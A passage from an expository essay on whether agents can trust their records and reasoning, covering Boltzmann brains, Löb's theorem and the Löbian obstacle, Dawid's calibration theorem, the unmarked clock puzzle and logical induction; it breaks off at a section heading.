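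Realists, who think that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them, think even this gives convention too large a role. They argue that newer methods would not keep improving on older ones, and instruments as different as a thermocouple and a tube of alcohol would not give similar results, unless they responded to the same thing. This is a good argument that temperature exists, but a weaker one for any particular scale, because two instruments can respond to the same thing and still need a rule for converting one's readings into the other's.

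Bas van Fraassen gives theory a larger part. He describes measurement on two levels. Physically, an instrument interacts with an object and ends up with a reading. In the abstract, the measurement places the object in some region of the states that a background theory allows. If a thermometer reads 22 and is accurate to half a degree, the room lies between 21.5 and 22.5 on the theory's scale. Without the theory, the reading is only the height of a column of mercury. Van Fraassen also argues that nobody can say what counts as a measurement of temperature without saying what temperature is, or say what temperature is without saying what counts as measuring it. A modern physicist can calculate how large Regnault's errors were, but she uses a theory that his results helped to establish.

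Eran Tal draws a related distinction between an instrument's indication and a measurement outcome, which is the starting point of Venner's (2022) *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*. An indication is the state the instrument ends up in, such as the height of the mercury. An outcome is a claim about the object, which people reach using a model of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings interact. The model might, for example, correct for the expansion of the glass and attach an uncertainty to the result. On this view, only the outcomes ought to agree. Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed because he used the same scale for both, and a user who corrected each one for its own glass could have brought their results much closer together.

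Suppose two thermometers in the same bath give outcomes of 22.3 and 22.6 degrees, each with an uncertainty of 0.2. The ranges overlap, so the results are compatible. If the users had claimed an uncertainty of 0.05, the results would conflict, and the users would have to improve one of the models or admit that they had been too confident. They could restore agreement by increasing the uncertainties, but an outcome of 22 give or take 10 is of little use. Agreement is stronger evidence when the claimed uncertainties are smaller.

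## Boltzmann brains and trust in memory

Regnault relied on his notebooks to compare readings from different days. Checking one page against another might have exposed a mistake, but he could consult only the pages and memories that existed when he checked. An argument from statistical physics seems to show that all such records are probably false. In a universe that lasts long enough, the argument goes, someone who remembers a past is far more likely to be a chance arrangement of particles than a person with a real history. Physicists call an observer formed by chance a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped found the field in the nineteenth century.

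### Entropy and fluctuations

Scharnhorst, Wolpert and Rovelli (2024), in *Boltzmann Bridges*, use a box of particles that has two halves with a small opening between them. Suppose it holds 50 particles. Only one arrangement puts no particles on the left, about 10 billion arrangements put ten there, and about 126 trillion put 25 there. Boltzmann's entropy is

S = k log W,

where W is the number of arrangements that look the same from outside and k is a constant. With k set to 1 and natural logarithms, the entropies are 0, 23.1 and 32.5.

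If the particles switch sides at random, a gas that starts with none on the left will almost certainly spread out, because so many more arrangements are spread out. It then stays close to an even split, which is its equilibrium, but it sometimes fluctuates away from it. The probability of finding it with an entropy ΔS below the maximum follows the rule

P(ΔS) ∝ e^(−ΔS).

Entropy drops by 9.4 when ten particles are on the left and by 32.5 when none are. The smaller fluctuation is therefore about e^23.1, or 10 billion, times as common.

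Suppose someone opens the box and finds ten particles on the left. If each particle has a 1% chance of switching sides at each step, the expected number on the left 50 steps later is 19.5. The rule for switching is the same in both directions of time, so without further information the expected number 50 steps earlier is also 19.5. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) explains that the statistics predicting higher entropy in the future also seem to imply higher entropy in the past. Josef Loschmidt raised this problem in the 1870s.

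### From a gas to a brain

In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Sean Carroll (2017) describes two of the explanations Boltzmann suggested for why entropy rises in only one direction of time. The first is that the universe began in a very improbable, low-entropy state. Philosophers now call this the past hypothesis, and *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) presents a special initial condition of this kind as the standard explanation. The second is that the universe is infinitely old and mostly in equilibrium, and that we live in a region that has fluctuated out of it.

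In 1931, Arthur Eddington found the flaw in the second suggestion. Large fluctuations are exponentially rarer than small ones, so a universe of this type that contains physicists should be as disordered as their existence allows, without a galaxy full of orderly stars. Later physicists took the reasoning to its limit, a single brain surrounded by equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to records. Carroll's example is a photograph of a birthday party. Suppose entropy must drop by 20 for a fluctuation to produce the photograph alone, and by 50 for it to produce the party and then the photograph. There would be e^30, or about 10 trillion, photographs of parties that never happened for every accurate one. Real objects contain so many particles that the true ratio would be far larger.

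Carroll argues that evolution is a much likelier source of brains than chance only because the early universe had very low entropy. In a world that starts in equilibrium, chance is far less likely to produce a whole biosphere that then evolves brains than to produce one brain directly.

Carroll estimates that a brain can form by random fluctuation in the extremely cold, empty universe that cosmologists expect in the distant future only if entropy drops by about 10^66. He compares two universes of the same size. The first lasts 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of ours, and almost certainly never produces a Boltzmann brain. The second lasts e^(10^122) seconds and produces about e^(10^122) of them, because multiplying by the tiny probability e^(−10^66) barely changes the exponent. Neither universe has more than about 10^124 ordinary observers, even on generous assumptions.

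We don't know which of the two our universe resembles. Its expansion is accelerating, and if whatever drives the acceleration is constant, space will settle at a temperature slightly above absolute zero, much like an eternal box of gas. But Carroll and two colleagues have argued that nothing fluctuates in the final quantum state, because that state does not change with time. Space might also decay into a different form before any brains appear. These possibilities affect only the version of the argument that counts observers. Loschmidt's version does not depend on the distant future, because it concerns what the present state implies about the past.

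### Looking again

An observer could try to settle the matter by experiment. Astronomers detect microwave radiation that appears to be left over from the early universe. If this radiation were a chance pattern near the telescope, it would very probably be gone a moment later, so the observer looks again and finds that it is still there.

This test could have failed, unlike Roxanne's daily comparison of her gauge with itself. But once the test is over, the observer has only a memory of passing it. Carroll points out that in a universe dominated by fluctuations, most observers with that memory are fluctuations who never took a second look. The second look is therefore good evidence only for someone who trusts a memory that is a few seconds old.

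This is why Carroll rejects the usual argument against such universes, which is that most observers in them are Boltzmann brains and we are not. Nobody has data showing that they are not a fluctuation with their present memories. Carroll also doubts that we should reason as if we were typical of all observers. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they exist, a typical observer in the solar system is one of them. If we assumed we were typical, being human would therefore be enough to reduce the probability that they exist to below 1%, even if we had never observed Jupiter.

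### Cognitive instability

Carroll's own objection is that these theories are cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. A physicist comes to believe such a theory because of experiments, calculations and observations of distant galaxies. But the theory implies that the physicist's memories of all these are probably chance patterns, including the memory of deriving this implication, so accepting the theory removes the reasons for accepting it. Carroll concludes that such theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

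A theory that predicts a universe full of Boltzmann brains could still be true, even if nobody in that universe could have good reason to believe it. Carroll accepts that we might be fluctuations with false memories, but he recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it, partly on pragmatic grounds.

That step needs more support than the instability provides. Whether space will last for e^(10^122) seconds is a question about physics, and the answer does not depend on what would be convenient for physicists. Carroll considers a milder policy of keeping the theory and assuming only that we are not among its fluctuations. He rejects it because it sorts observers by whether their memories are accurate, which they cannot check. But his own policy rules out cosmological theories before anyone has tested them, which is the kind of presumption he criticised in the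 case of Jupiter.

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, work out what follows from the instability alone. Let *a* be the claim that our scientific records are reliable and *b* the claim that we are Boltzmann brains. The unstable argument asserts that P(b | a) is close to 1, because reliable records support the physics that predicts the brains, and that P(a | b) is close to 0. By Bayes' rule,

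P(a) / P(b) = P(a | b) / P(b | a).

If the two conditional probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the ratio is about 0.01, so the probability that the records are reliable is at most about 1%. Together, the two assumptions make the Boltzmann brain hypothesis much more probable than reliable records, so they do not refute it. Someone who is also confident in the records holds three incompatible beliefs and has to give one up, but the contradiction does not determine which.

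Wolpert and colleagues show that even P(a | b) is open to question. A memory exchanges heat and matter with its surroundings, so its entropy could have been rising normally while the entropy of the whole universe was falling. Some records might then be accurate even if we are in a fluctuation. P(b | a) is the more obvious one to give up, since it is strange to hold that if our records are reliable, we are almost certainly in a situation where records are unreliable.

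### The reply from Rovelli and Wolpert

The standard argument for Boltzmann brains starts from the laws of physics and our present data, and concludes that we are probably fluctuations. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, object that nobody can infer those laws from present data alone, because a law relates the state of the world at one time to its state at another. A physicist who uses today's printout as evidence for Newton's laws also has to know how the experiment began, and learns this from notes or memory.

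There are then two possibilities. If we assume that such records are reliable, we have evidence for the laws, but we have also assumed that we are not Boltzmann brains. If we do not assume it, we have no evidence for the laws, and the argument lacks a premise. In symbols, with B for the brain hypothesis, D for present data, L for the laws and R for the reliability of records,

P(B | D, L) ≈ 1, but P(B | D, L, R) ≈ 0.

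Both can be true, because adding evidence can reverse a conclusion. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the standard argument to convicting a man on one security video when a second shows a burglar firing the gun.

A defender could treat the laws as a fact about the world, regardless of what anyone knows about them, and ask what they imply. Rovelli and Wolpert answer that a probability depends on what someone takes to be reliable, and that people take the laws to be reliable only because they trust their records. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that science has shown that we are Boltzmann brains. It leaves the hypothesis with no argument for it but gives no independent reason to assume R, as Rovelli and Wolpert accept. They regard the reliability of records as a guess that leads to a coherent and predictive picture of the world, and the brain hypothesis as one of countless possibilities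 that no data could exclude.

### Which times to condition on

Suppose it is now step 100 and the box of particles has ten on the left. The expected number on the left at earlier steps depends heavily on what the calculation takes as given, and the table gives that number for three choices.

| Treated as known | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 75 | Step 100 (now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the present: ten on the left | 23.0 | 19.5 | 15.9 | 10 |
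| Only the beginning: none on the left | 0 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| Both | 0 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 10 |

The first row is Loschmidt's past, in which the particles were more evenly spread earlier and the present is a low point. The second is the past hypothesis. The third is what Scharnhorst and colleagues call a Boltzmann bridge, a random history fixed at both ends. If I is the initial state, F the final state and M a state in between, then

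P(M | I, F) = P(M | I) × P(F | M) / P(F | I).

On the bridge, entropy is expected to rise at first and then fall slightly towards the present. All three rows use the same rule for how particles move, and this rule does not determine which row to use. *Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges* (2026), which extends the idea to quantum systems, similarly argues that the usual claim that entropy should rise from a low starting point is incomplete until someone specifies what information it is conditional on.

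The third row is not a reason to worry about the recent past, because a box that started with no particles on the left has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of having exactly ten there at step 100. Scharnhorst and colleagues expect that with very many particles, the probability of a present state that violates the second law, which says that entropy does not decrease, becomes almost zero.

In their 2025 paper, Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the past hypothesis have the same form. Each fixes the universe's entropy at a single moment, the present for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the Big Bang for the past hypothesis. Bayesian reasoning requires people to condition on everything they have good reason to believe. Anyone who trusts both the cosmological evidence and measurements of the present should therefore fix the entropy at both moments, which rules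 out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. But cosmological evidence also consists of present records, so using it to fix the entropy at the Big Bang already assumes that some records are reliable.

They also describe a variant that avoids the charge of cognitive instability. Suppose entropy in the fluctuation was lowest in the year 1000 and has risen ever since. Every laboratory notebook can then be accurate, and a believer in the hypothesis can keep all the experimental evidence for the laws of physics. Yet Roman ruins would be chance arrangements of stone. The charge of instability therefore excludes only fluctuations recent enough to undermine the evidence for the theory. If the low point is placed at the Big Bang, the hypothesis becomes a version of the past hypothesis.

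Wolpert and colleagues are more guarded than Rovelli and Wolpert were a year earlier. They say the standard argument does not establish the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the standard criticisms do not refute it. They also argue that before the cosmological discoveries of the twentieth century, scientists should have considered the hypothesis as probable as the second law. This seems too strong. A Victorian physicist with a written record that a glass of water had contained ice an hour earlier already had evidence of lower entropy in the past. The evidence concerned a glass rather than the universe, but it required the same trust in records that cosmologists need.

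### How a physical memory works

Wolpert and the philosopher Jens Kipper have studied what makes a record informative. Wolpert and colleagues summarise the account with two examples, the craters on the moon and a line of footprints on a beach. The footprints are informative because the beach was smooth before anyone walked on it. If beaches were normally covered with foot-shaped hollows, a line of them would not show that anyone had passed.

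A single bit of memory needs a known initial state, just as a pointer needs a ready state. Suppose a sensor flips the bit when someone crosses the beach, which happens on half of all days, and the bit now reads 1. If it was 99% likely to start the day at 0, the probability of a crossing is 99%. If it was equally likely to start at 0 or 1, the probability is still 50%, the same as without the reading.

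A note saying that someone reset the bit this morning would help, but the note is also a memory with its own initial state. No note is necessary for the beach, because the tide smooths the sand into nearly the same shape whatever pattern it had before. Under reversible laws, the lost detail cannot vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as heat and raises their entropy. The second law thus makes it possible to know the sand's initial state without having recorded it.

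This also explains why footprints reveal yesterday's walkers and not tomorrow's. We know the beach was smooth before the walk, but we don't similarly know what state it will be in after tomorrow's walk. Wolpert and colleagues think human memory works this way too, although nobody knows the details.

Records are reliable because of the second law, which people believe because of records. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the only known way to establish the second law ultimately assumes it. Rovelli and Wolpert consider this circularity unavoidable but harmless as long as the whole picture is coherent and makes successful predictions. Coherence counts against the ordinary Boltzmann brain hypothesis, which undermines the physics it starts from. It is less useful against the hypothesis of a fluctuation in the year 1000, which predicts the same experimental results from now on.

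### What an agent may assume about its past

An agent that assumes nothing about its records cannot learn any law that connects one time with another, so it cannot even calculate that its memories are probably false. If it assumes that its records are mostly reliable, it can learn the laws, infer that entropy was lower in the past, and explain why its memory works. However, it cannot use any record to support this assumption without already relying on it. The assumption is similar in this respect to Wright's default entitlement to trust perception.

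The agent could instead assume the past hypothesis, a single claim about the early universe that helps explain why so many different records agree. But the hypothesis does not guarantee that any particular record is accurate, so the agent still has to compare copies, and its general trust in records allows it to discover that one of them is wrong.

The agent may not need to be confident in its memory to act on it. Suppose the robot remembers that the room was cold a minute ago and is deciding whether to turn on the heater. If the robot is a momentary fluctuation, it will probably be gone before the heater has any effect, so its choice matters mainly if the room and the memory are real. It would therefore do best to act on its records even if it gave them only a 1% chance of being reliable. This is a reason to use the memory, but it isn't evidence that the room was ever cold.

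## Whether an agent can trust its own confidence

To act on its memory, the robot needs to estimate the probability that the memory is reliable, and it makes this estimate with its own reasoning. If the reasoning is faulty, the estimate may be wrong even when the thermometer and the memory are sound. The robot could try to check its reasoning, but it would have to use that same reasoning to do so. This problem matters most in mathematical proof, where reasoning looks safest.

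### Löb's theorem

Suppose the robot accepts a statement only when it can prove it in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Logicians can translate statements about programs and proofs into statements about numbers. So the robot can also try to prove the claim that Peano arithmetic proves a statement p, which logicians write as □p.

The robot would like to establish that its proofs are trustworthy. For any statement p, this means proving □p → p: if p has a proof, then p is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how rarely this is possible:

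If Peano arithmetic proves □p → p, then it proves p.

So the robot can get this assurance only for statements it can prove anyway. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove 0 = 1, so it also cannot prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true. The robot therefore cannot get this assurance for every p.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If the system could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, it could also prove the hypothesis itself, which is false.

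The theorem rests on three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists:

- if the system proves p, it also proves □p;
- the system proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q);
- the system proves □p → □□p.

The proof also needs a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → p. In words, ψ is "If this sentence is provable, then p." Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves supplies one. The argument then runs as follows:

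1. If ψ is provable, so is □ψ → p, because the two are equivalent. By the first condition, □ψ is provable as well. Together they give a proof of p.
2. The second and third conditions let the system carry out step 1 itself, so it proves □ψ → □p.
3. Now suppose that the system proves □p → p. Combined with step 2, this gives □ψ → p.
4. But □ψ → p is equivalent to ψ, so the system has proved ψ.
5. By the first condition it also proves □ψ, and then step 3 gives p.

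If p is 0 = 1, then □p → p amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. Löb's theorem then yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because it proves everything. If the robot found a proof that its axioms are consistent, it would have learned that they contradict one another.

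The robot can still assert p once it has a proof of p, but the theorem prevents it from vouching in advance for proofs it has not seen. This becomes a problem when an agent designs its own replacement. Suppose the robot considers installing a new control program that will take any action it can prove safe. To approve the program, the robot tries to prove that whatever the program proves safe is safe. If both use Peano arithmetic, Löb's theorem prevents this. The robot could approve a program with weaker axioms, but that program could approve only a still weaker one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses this difficulty under its usual name, the Löbian obstacle.

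The robot could also adopt the axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, as most mathematicians believe. The enlarged system can justify trust in the old one but not in itself, much as the last check by one of Wolpert's devices remains unchecked. Limiting the search to a fixed number of steps does not help either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to proofs of limited length.

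Formal theories of belief have the same problem. In the logic KD45, a common model of belief, the agent never believes a contradiction, and it believes this about itself. This belief about itself is □p → p, where p is a contradiction. If the language also contains sentences that refer to themselves, the agent must believe the contradiction, by Löb's argument. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds that other standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way, and proposes two replacements. Any repair must give up either one of the three conditions that Löb's argument uses, the self-referring sentences, or the agent's built-in trust in itself.

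### Dawid's calibration theorem

The robot can prove little about tomorrow's temperature, but it can give probabilities. These have forecast calibration if they match frequencies, so that events it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a Bayesian forecaster must be certain of its own calibration in the long run. The theorem has these conditions:

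- The forecaster is coherent, meaning that it has a single probability distribution over everything it could observe, and this distribution obeys the laws of probability.
- It makes one forecast a day, which is the conditional probability of the event given everything it has learned so far.
- It learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and it forgets nothing.
- A rule picks out days for a test, using only what the forecaster knows before the outcome.

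The rule might pick every day with a forecast between 69% and 71%, or every day after a cold one. Among the days it has picked by day k, let p_k be the fraction on which the event happened and π_k the average forecast. The forecaster gives probability one to the following claim: if the rule picks infinitely many days, then

p_k − π_k → 0.

The error on each picked day is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) minus the forecast. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected error is zero whatever has happened before. Over n picked days, the standard deviation of the average error is at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 days.

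But this certainty holds only under the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose that each day the robot names a temperature that it thinks the next day's has a 50% chance of exceeding, and the actual temperature is higher on 80 of the first 100 days. Under the robot's probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. Yet the robot still thinks its next forecast has a 50% chance of being exceeded, because it took those 100 days into account when choosing it. As Dawid puts it, such a forecaster must discount the possibility of miscalibration "however strong the evidence against him might be".

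If it rains on only 20% of the days that a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster could correct for this by saying 20% instead. Dawid objects that this gives one event two probabilities on the same evidence, since the forecaster already knew its record when it arrived at 30%. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that also casts doubt on such corrections. One difficulty is that the corrected probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of ten events will happen, and that each has a probability of 10%. The probability that one of any given three will happen is then 30%. If the correction turns every 30% into 20%, each event must get about 6.7%, and the ten probabilities add up to only 67%.

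Dawid found it unacceptable to give probability zero to something that could easily happen, and wrote that his confidence in coherence as a universal standard was shaken. He recommended that people treat their own probabilities like those of a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it seems to work and change when it fails. He admitted that this approach is incoherent and might not even improve calibration.

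In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane defended the theorem's conclusion as reasonable for someone who meets its conditions. Such a person has decided beforehand how to respond to every possible discovery, so nothing that happens later is a reason to change the plan. A finite record also can't contradict a claim about an infinite limit. But Kadane also thought that nobody could meet the conditions, because no one could even list everything they might learn. The robot with the leaky memory chip can't meet them either, because they require it to forget nothing.

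### A sequence that defeats the forecaster

Dawid noted that a forecaster's certainty would be justified if the forecaster were calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. He doubted that such a forecaster could exist, and Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that it cannot.

Oakes let the true chance of an event depend on the forecast x. The chance is x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x when x is greater. A forecast of 20% then comes with a chance of 70%, and a forecast of 70% with a chance of 30%. The chance never equals the forecast. If the forecaster uses a value infinitely often, the event's long-run frequency on those occasions will therefore almost surely differ from that value.

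A simpler version involves no chance. Suppose a caretaker reads the robot's forecast each evening. If the robot gives a warm room a probability of 50% or less, the caretaker turns the heating on. Otherwise the caretaker leaves it off, and the room is cold. The robot treats the days as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. After r warm days out of n, its forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that Dawid also uses as an example.

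| Day | Forecast of a warm room | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | warm |
| 2 | 2/3 | cold |
| 3 | 1/2 | warm |
| 4 | 3/5 | cold |
| 5 | 1/2 | warm |
| 6 | 4/7 | cold |

The room alternates between warm and cold. The robot would pass a rough test, because its forecasts approach 50% and half the days are warm. But none of the days with forecasts above 50% is warm, so the robot fails a test that checks only those days, which it was also certain it would pass.

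A better forecaster would notice the alternation, but the caretaker would then produce a different sequence, because the outcome depends on whatever the forecast is. Such an opponent is less contrived for an embedded agent than it may seem for a dualistic one, because an embedded agent's forecasts are physical events that other people can read. Heating the room whenever a cold day looks likely is also a normal part of a caretaker's job.

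The forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing its forecasts partly at random. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%, and the caretaker must set the heating before seeing the forecast, the caretaker cannot make all the 49% days warm and all the 51% days cold. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a suitable random method passes the calibration test on every sequence with probability one. The method requires no knowledge of the weather, so good calibration does not show that an agent knows much about individual days. Dawid had already noted that a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated.

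### Whether the certainty is a fault

Belot (2013) argues in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* that sequences like the caretaker's are the rule rather than the exception. Mark Schervish had shown in 1985 that every forecasting system is miscalibrated for uncountably many sequences. Belot proves that miscalibration is typical in the topological sense.

"Typical" here concerns the ways a finite history could continue, not their probability. After 1,000 days of good forecasts, 9,000 days with the caretaker would ruin the robot's record, and a similar continuation is possible after any history, however long. Such breakdowns keep recurring in all but a topologically negligible set of sequences, yet the Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to their recurring forever. Belot calls this sort of overconfidence "orgulity", an old word for pride.

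In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply that the topological standard is self-defeating because it requires extreme beliefs. In a sequence of coin tosses that is typical by this standard, the share of heads keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Someone who treated typical sequences as near-certain would have to expect this before the first toss. They suggest that Bayesians are modest if new facts can resolve their disagreements.

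Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never endorsed such strong conditions. They compare his argument to one by Bruno de Finetti, who thought people should at least be allowed to regard all whole numbers as equally likely, and so objected to making compulsory an axiom of probability that forbids this. Similarly, a critic can object that Bayesianism forbids any doubt about one's own long-run calibration, without claiming that everyone ought to have such doubts. This version of the objection seems right. The swinging sequences show that topology is a poor guide to what to expect, but they do not explain why a robot should be unable to assign even a one-in-a-million probability to its own failure.

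Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the argument against Bayesians who assign a single exact probability to everything, but thinks it does not extend neatly to those who use a set of probability distributions. For example, the robot could keep both its coin model and a model in which warm and cold days alternate. The coin model implies that the robot's coin-based forecasts will pass every test, while the alternating model implies that they will fail one. The robot is then no longer certain either way, but a probability anywhere between 0 and 1 offers little guidance on whether to rely on the next forecast.

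### The unmarked clock

An agent can also doubt its confidence in a single reading. Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, discusses a case that Timothy Williamson invented and David Christensen adapted. An unmarked clock has a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 17, but the viewer can tell only that it is at 16, 17 or 18, and gives each a probability of 1/3. (Elga reserves 1% for other positions, which makes no difference here.) The viewer knows that they would be unsure in the same way if the hand were at any other position.

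Now take the claim that the hand is at 16 or 18. The viewer gives it 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. How much the evidence supports it depends on where the hand really is:

| Hand at | Positions the evidence leaves open | Support for "16 or 18" |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15, 16, 17 | 1/3 |
| 17 | 16, 17, 18 | 2/3 |
| 18 | 17, 18, 19 | 1/3 |

If the claim is true, the evidence supports it only to degree 1/3. The viewer considers each row equally likely, so the viewer's estimate of the proper confidence is

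1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9.

The viewer is therefore 2/3 confident while thinking that 2/3 is probably too high and certainly not too low. This combination looks irrational. Elga compares the viewer to Pangloss, who is 99% confident that peace talks will succeed, although he knows he is often too optimistic and never too pessimistic.

Behind this impression is a principle that Elga calls Rational Reflection. If P is a rational person's probabilities and P′ is a set of probabilities that might be the ideal ones to have, then

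P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H).

Someone unsure which probabilities are ideal should then average the candidates, so the viewer's confidence should drop to 4/9. But the principle also has the unwelcome consequence that rational people could never doubt that their confidence was right. To see why, let H be the claim that P′ is ideal. The left side is then 1, so P′ must assign probability 1 to H.

Elga thinks that people who reason perfectly should sometimes be unsure that they do. Suppose ground control warns a pilot that there is a 99% chance that the cockpit is low on oxygen, which slightly impairs judgement but leaves people convinced that they are thinking clearly. In fact the air is normal and the pilot is reasoning perfectly, but it would be reckless for the pilot to be certain of this before being told.

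He therefore amends the principle:

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal).

The right side now takes account of the information that P′ is ideal, which P′ itself may lack. On the clock, the probabilities for a hand at 16 are ideal only if the hand is at 16, in which case "16 or 18" is certainly true. The same goes for 18, and at 17 the claim is certainly false. The average is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3,

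which is the confidence the viewer had to begin with.

Suppose the viewer is 2/3 confident that the hand is at 16 or 18, and is then told that the evidence supports only 1/3. The viewer should raise that confidence to 1, because the evidence supports only 1/3 when the hand is in fact at 16 or 18, and not otherwise. If Pangloss learned that his evidence supported only 66%, however, he should lower his confidence to about 66%, because he would have learned nothing else about the talks. So an agent that suspects its confidence is too high should ask what else would be true if the suspicion were correct, rather than lower its confidence automatically.

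McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, rejects the example, arguing that an ideal agent is subject only to random error, never to systematic error, and that Christensen and Elga ignore this. One way to understand the objection is to imagine that a hand at 17 looks like 16, 17 or 18 at random, and that the viewer always knows how it looks. A viewer to whom it looks like 17 assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three positions and knows that this is exactly what the appearance supports, so the puzzle disappears.

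Whether this answers Elga depends on how well an agent can read its own records. A robot that finds "17" in its memory knows what the record is, even if it doesn't know where the clock hand is. A person glancing at a clock has no such number, and may be unsure what impression the glance left. A robot with imprecise access to its own states would have the same problem.

### Logical induction

The results so far rule out various kinds of perfect self-trust. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner with imperfect self-trust. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about itself, and revises them as it computes longer.

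Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts that can be proved. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent Bayesian has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner that has not computed the digit might sensibly assign a probability of 10% to its being a 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. A separate deductive process outputs more theorems every day. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. Their computing time may grow at most polynomially with the number of days, and their trades must change continuously with the prices.

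A trader exploits the market if the plausible value of its holdings can rise without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A value is plausible if it is consistent with the theorems published so far. For example, if the market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, a trader can buy a share every day. It risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, and then gains 50 cents a day forever. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of the permitted kind exploits its prices.

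The robot's coin-based forecasts would fail this standard. When the room alternates between warm and cold, a trader can buy a "warm" share for 50 cents on odd days and sell one for more than 50 cents on even days, gaining at least 50 cents every time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give an algorithm for one. For any single trader, one can find prices at which the trader sees nothing worth buying or selling. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and each day sets prices that this trader cannot profit from.

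The continuity rule handles self-reference. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, the mathematical counterpart of the caretaker's heating. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above, no price would be stable. Because the rule makes their orders change gradually with the price, they neither buy nor sell at some price in between. Traders can see prices only with limited precision, and the inductor's price settles so close to 50 cents that they cannot tell whether it is above or below.

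### Calibration and self-trust in logical inductors

A logical inductor is calibrated in the following sense. Suppose a program can quickly write down a list of statements, each of which the axioms eventually prove or disprove. If the inductor gives infinitely many of them a probability of about 80%, and the fraction of those that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. Unlike Dawid's theorem, which concerns what the reasoner expects, this result concerns which statements are true. It does not contradict Oakes, because the permitted tests cannot change abruptly when a probability crosses a threshold.

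The fraction of statements at a given price that are true may never approach a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each group are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π too remote to compute in time. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each statement. Yet after a group of a billion true statements, nearly everything the inductor has priced at 50 cents is true, so it looks badly calibrated. In such cases they guarantee only that the average error comes back close to zero infinitely often. They can guarantee that it stays close to zero if the tested statements are far enough apart for a fast program to work out each answer before the inductor must price the next one.

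Inductors also come to know their own current prices accurately and to trust their future prices more than their present ones. Suppose a statement is priced at 50 cents today. Conditional on its price being above 80 cents next month, the inductor would, roughly speaking, already value it at 80 cents or more. People similarly trust their later reasoning when they expect to know more after working on a problem.

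This is compatible with Löb's theorem because the inductor's trust is a high probability learned from experience. For each day n, consider the statement that the axioms of arithmetic yield no contradiction in a proof of n symbols or fewer. If the axioms are consistent, each of these statements has a proof, though perhaps an extremely long one, and the probability the inductor assigns on day n to that day's statement approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results, began to believe the rest. By contrast, assuming that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the claim that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction, the probability of that claim stays some distance from both 0 and 1 forever.

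### What a logical inductor cannot guarantee

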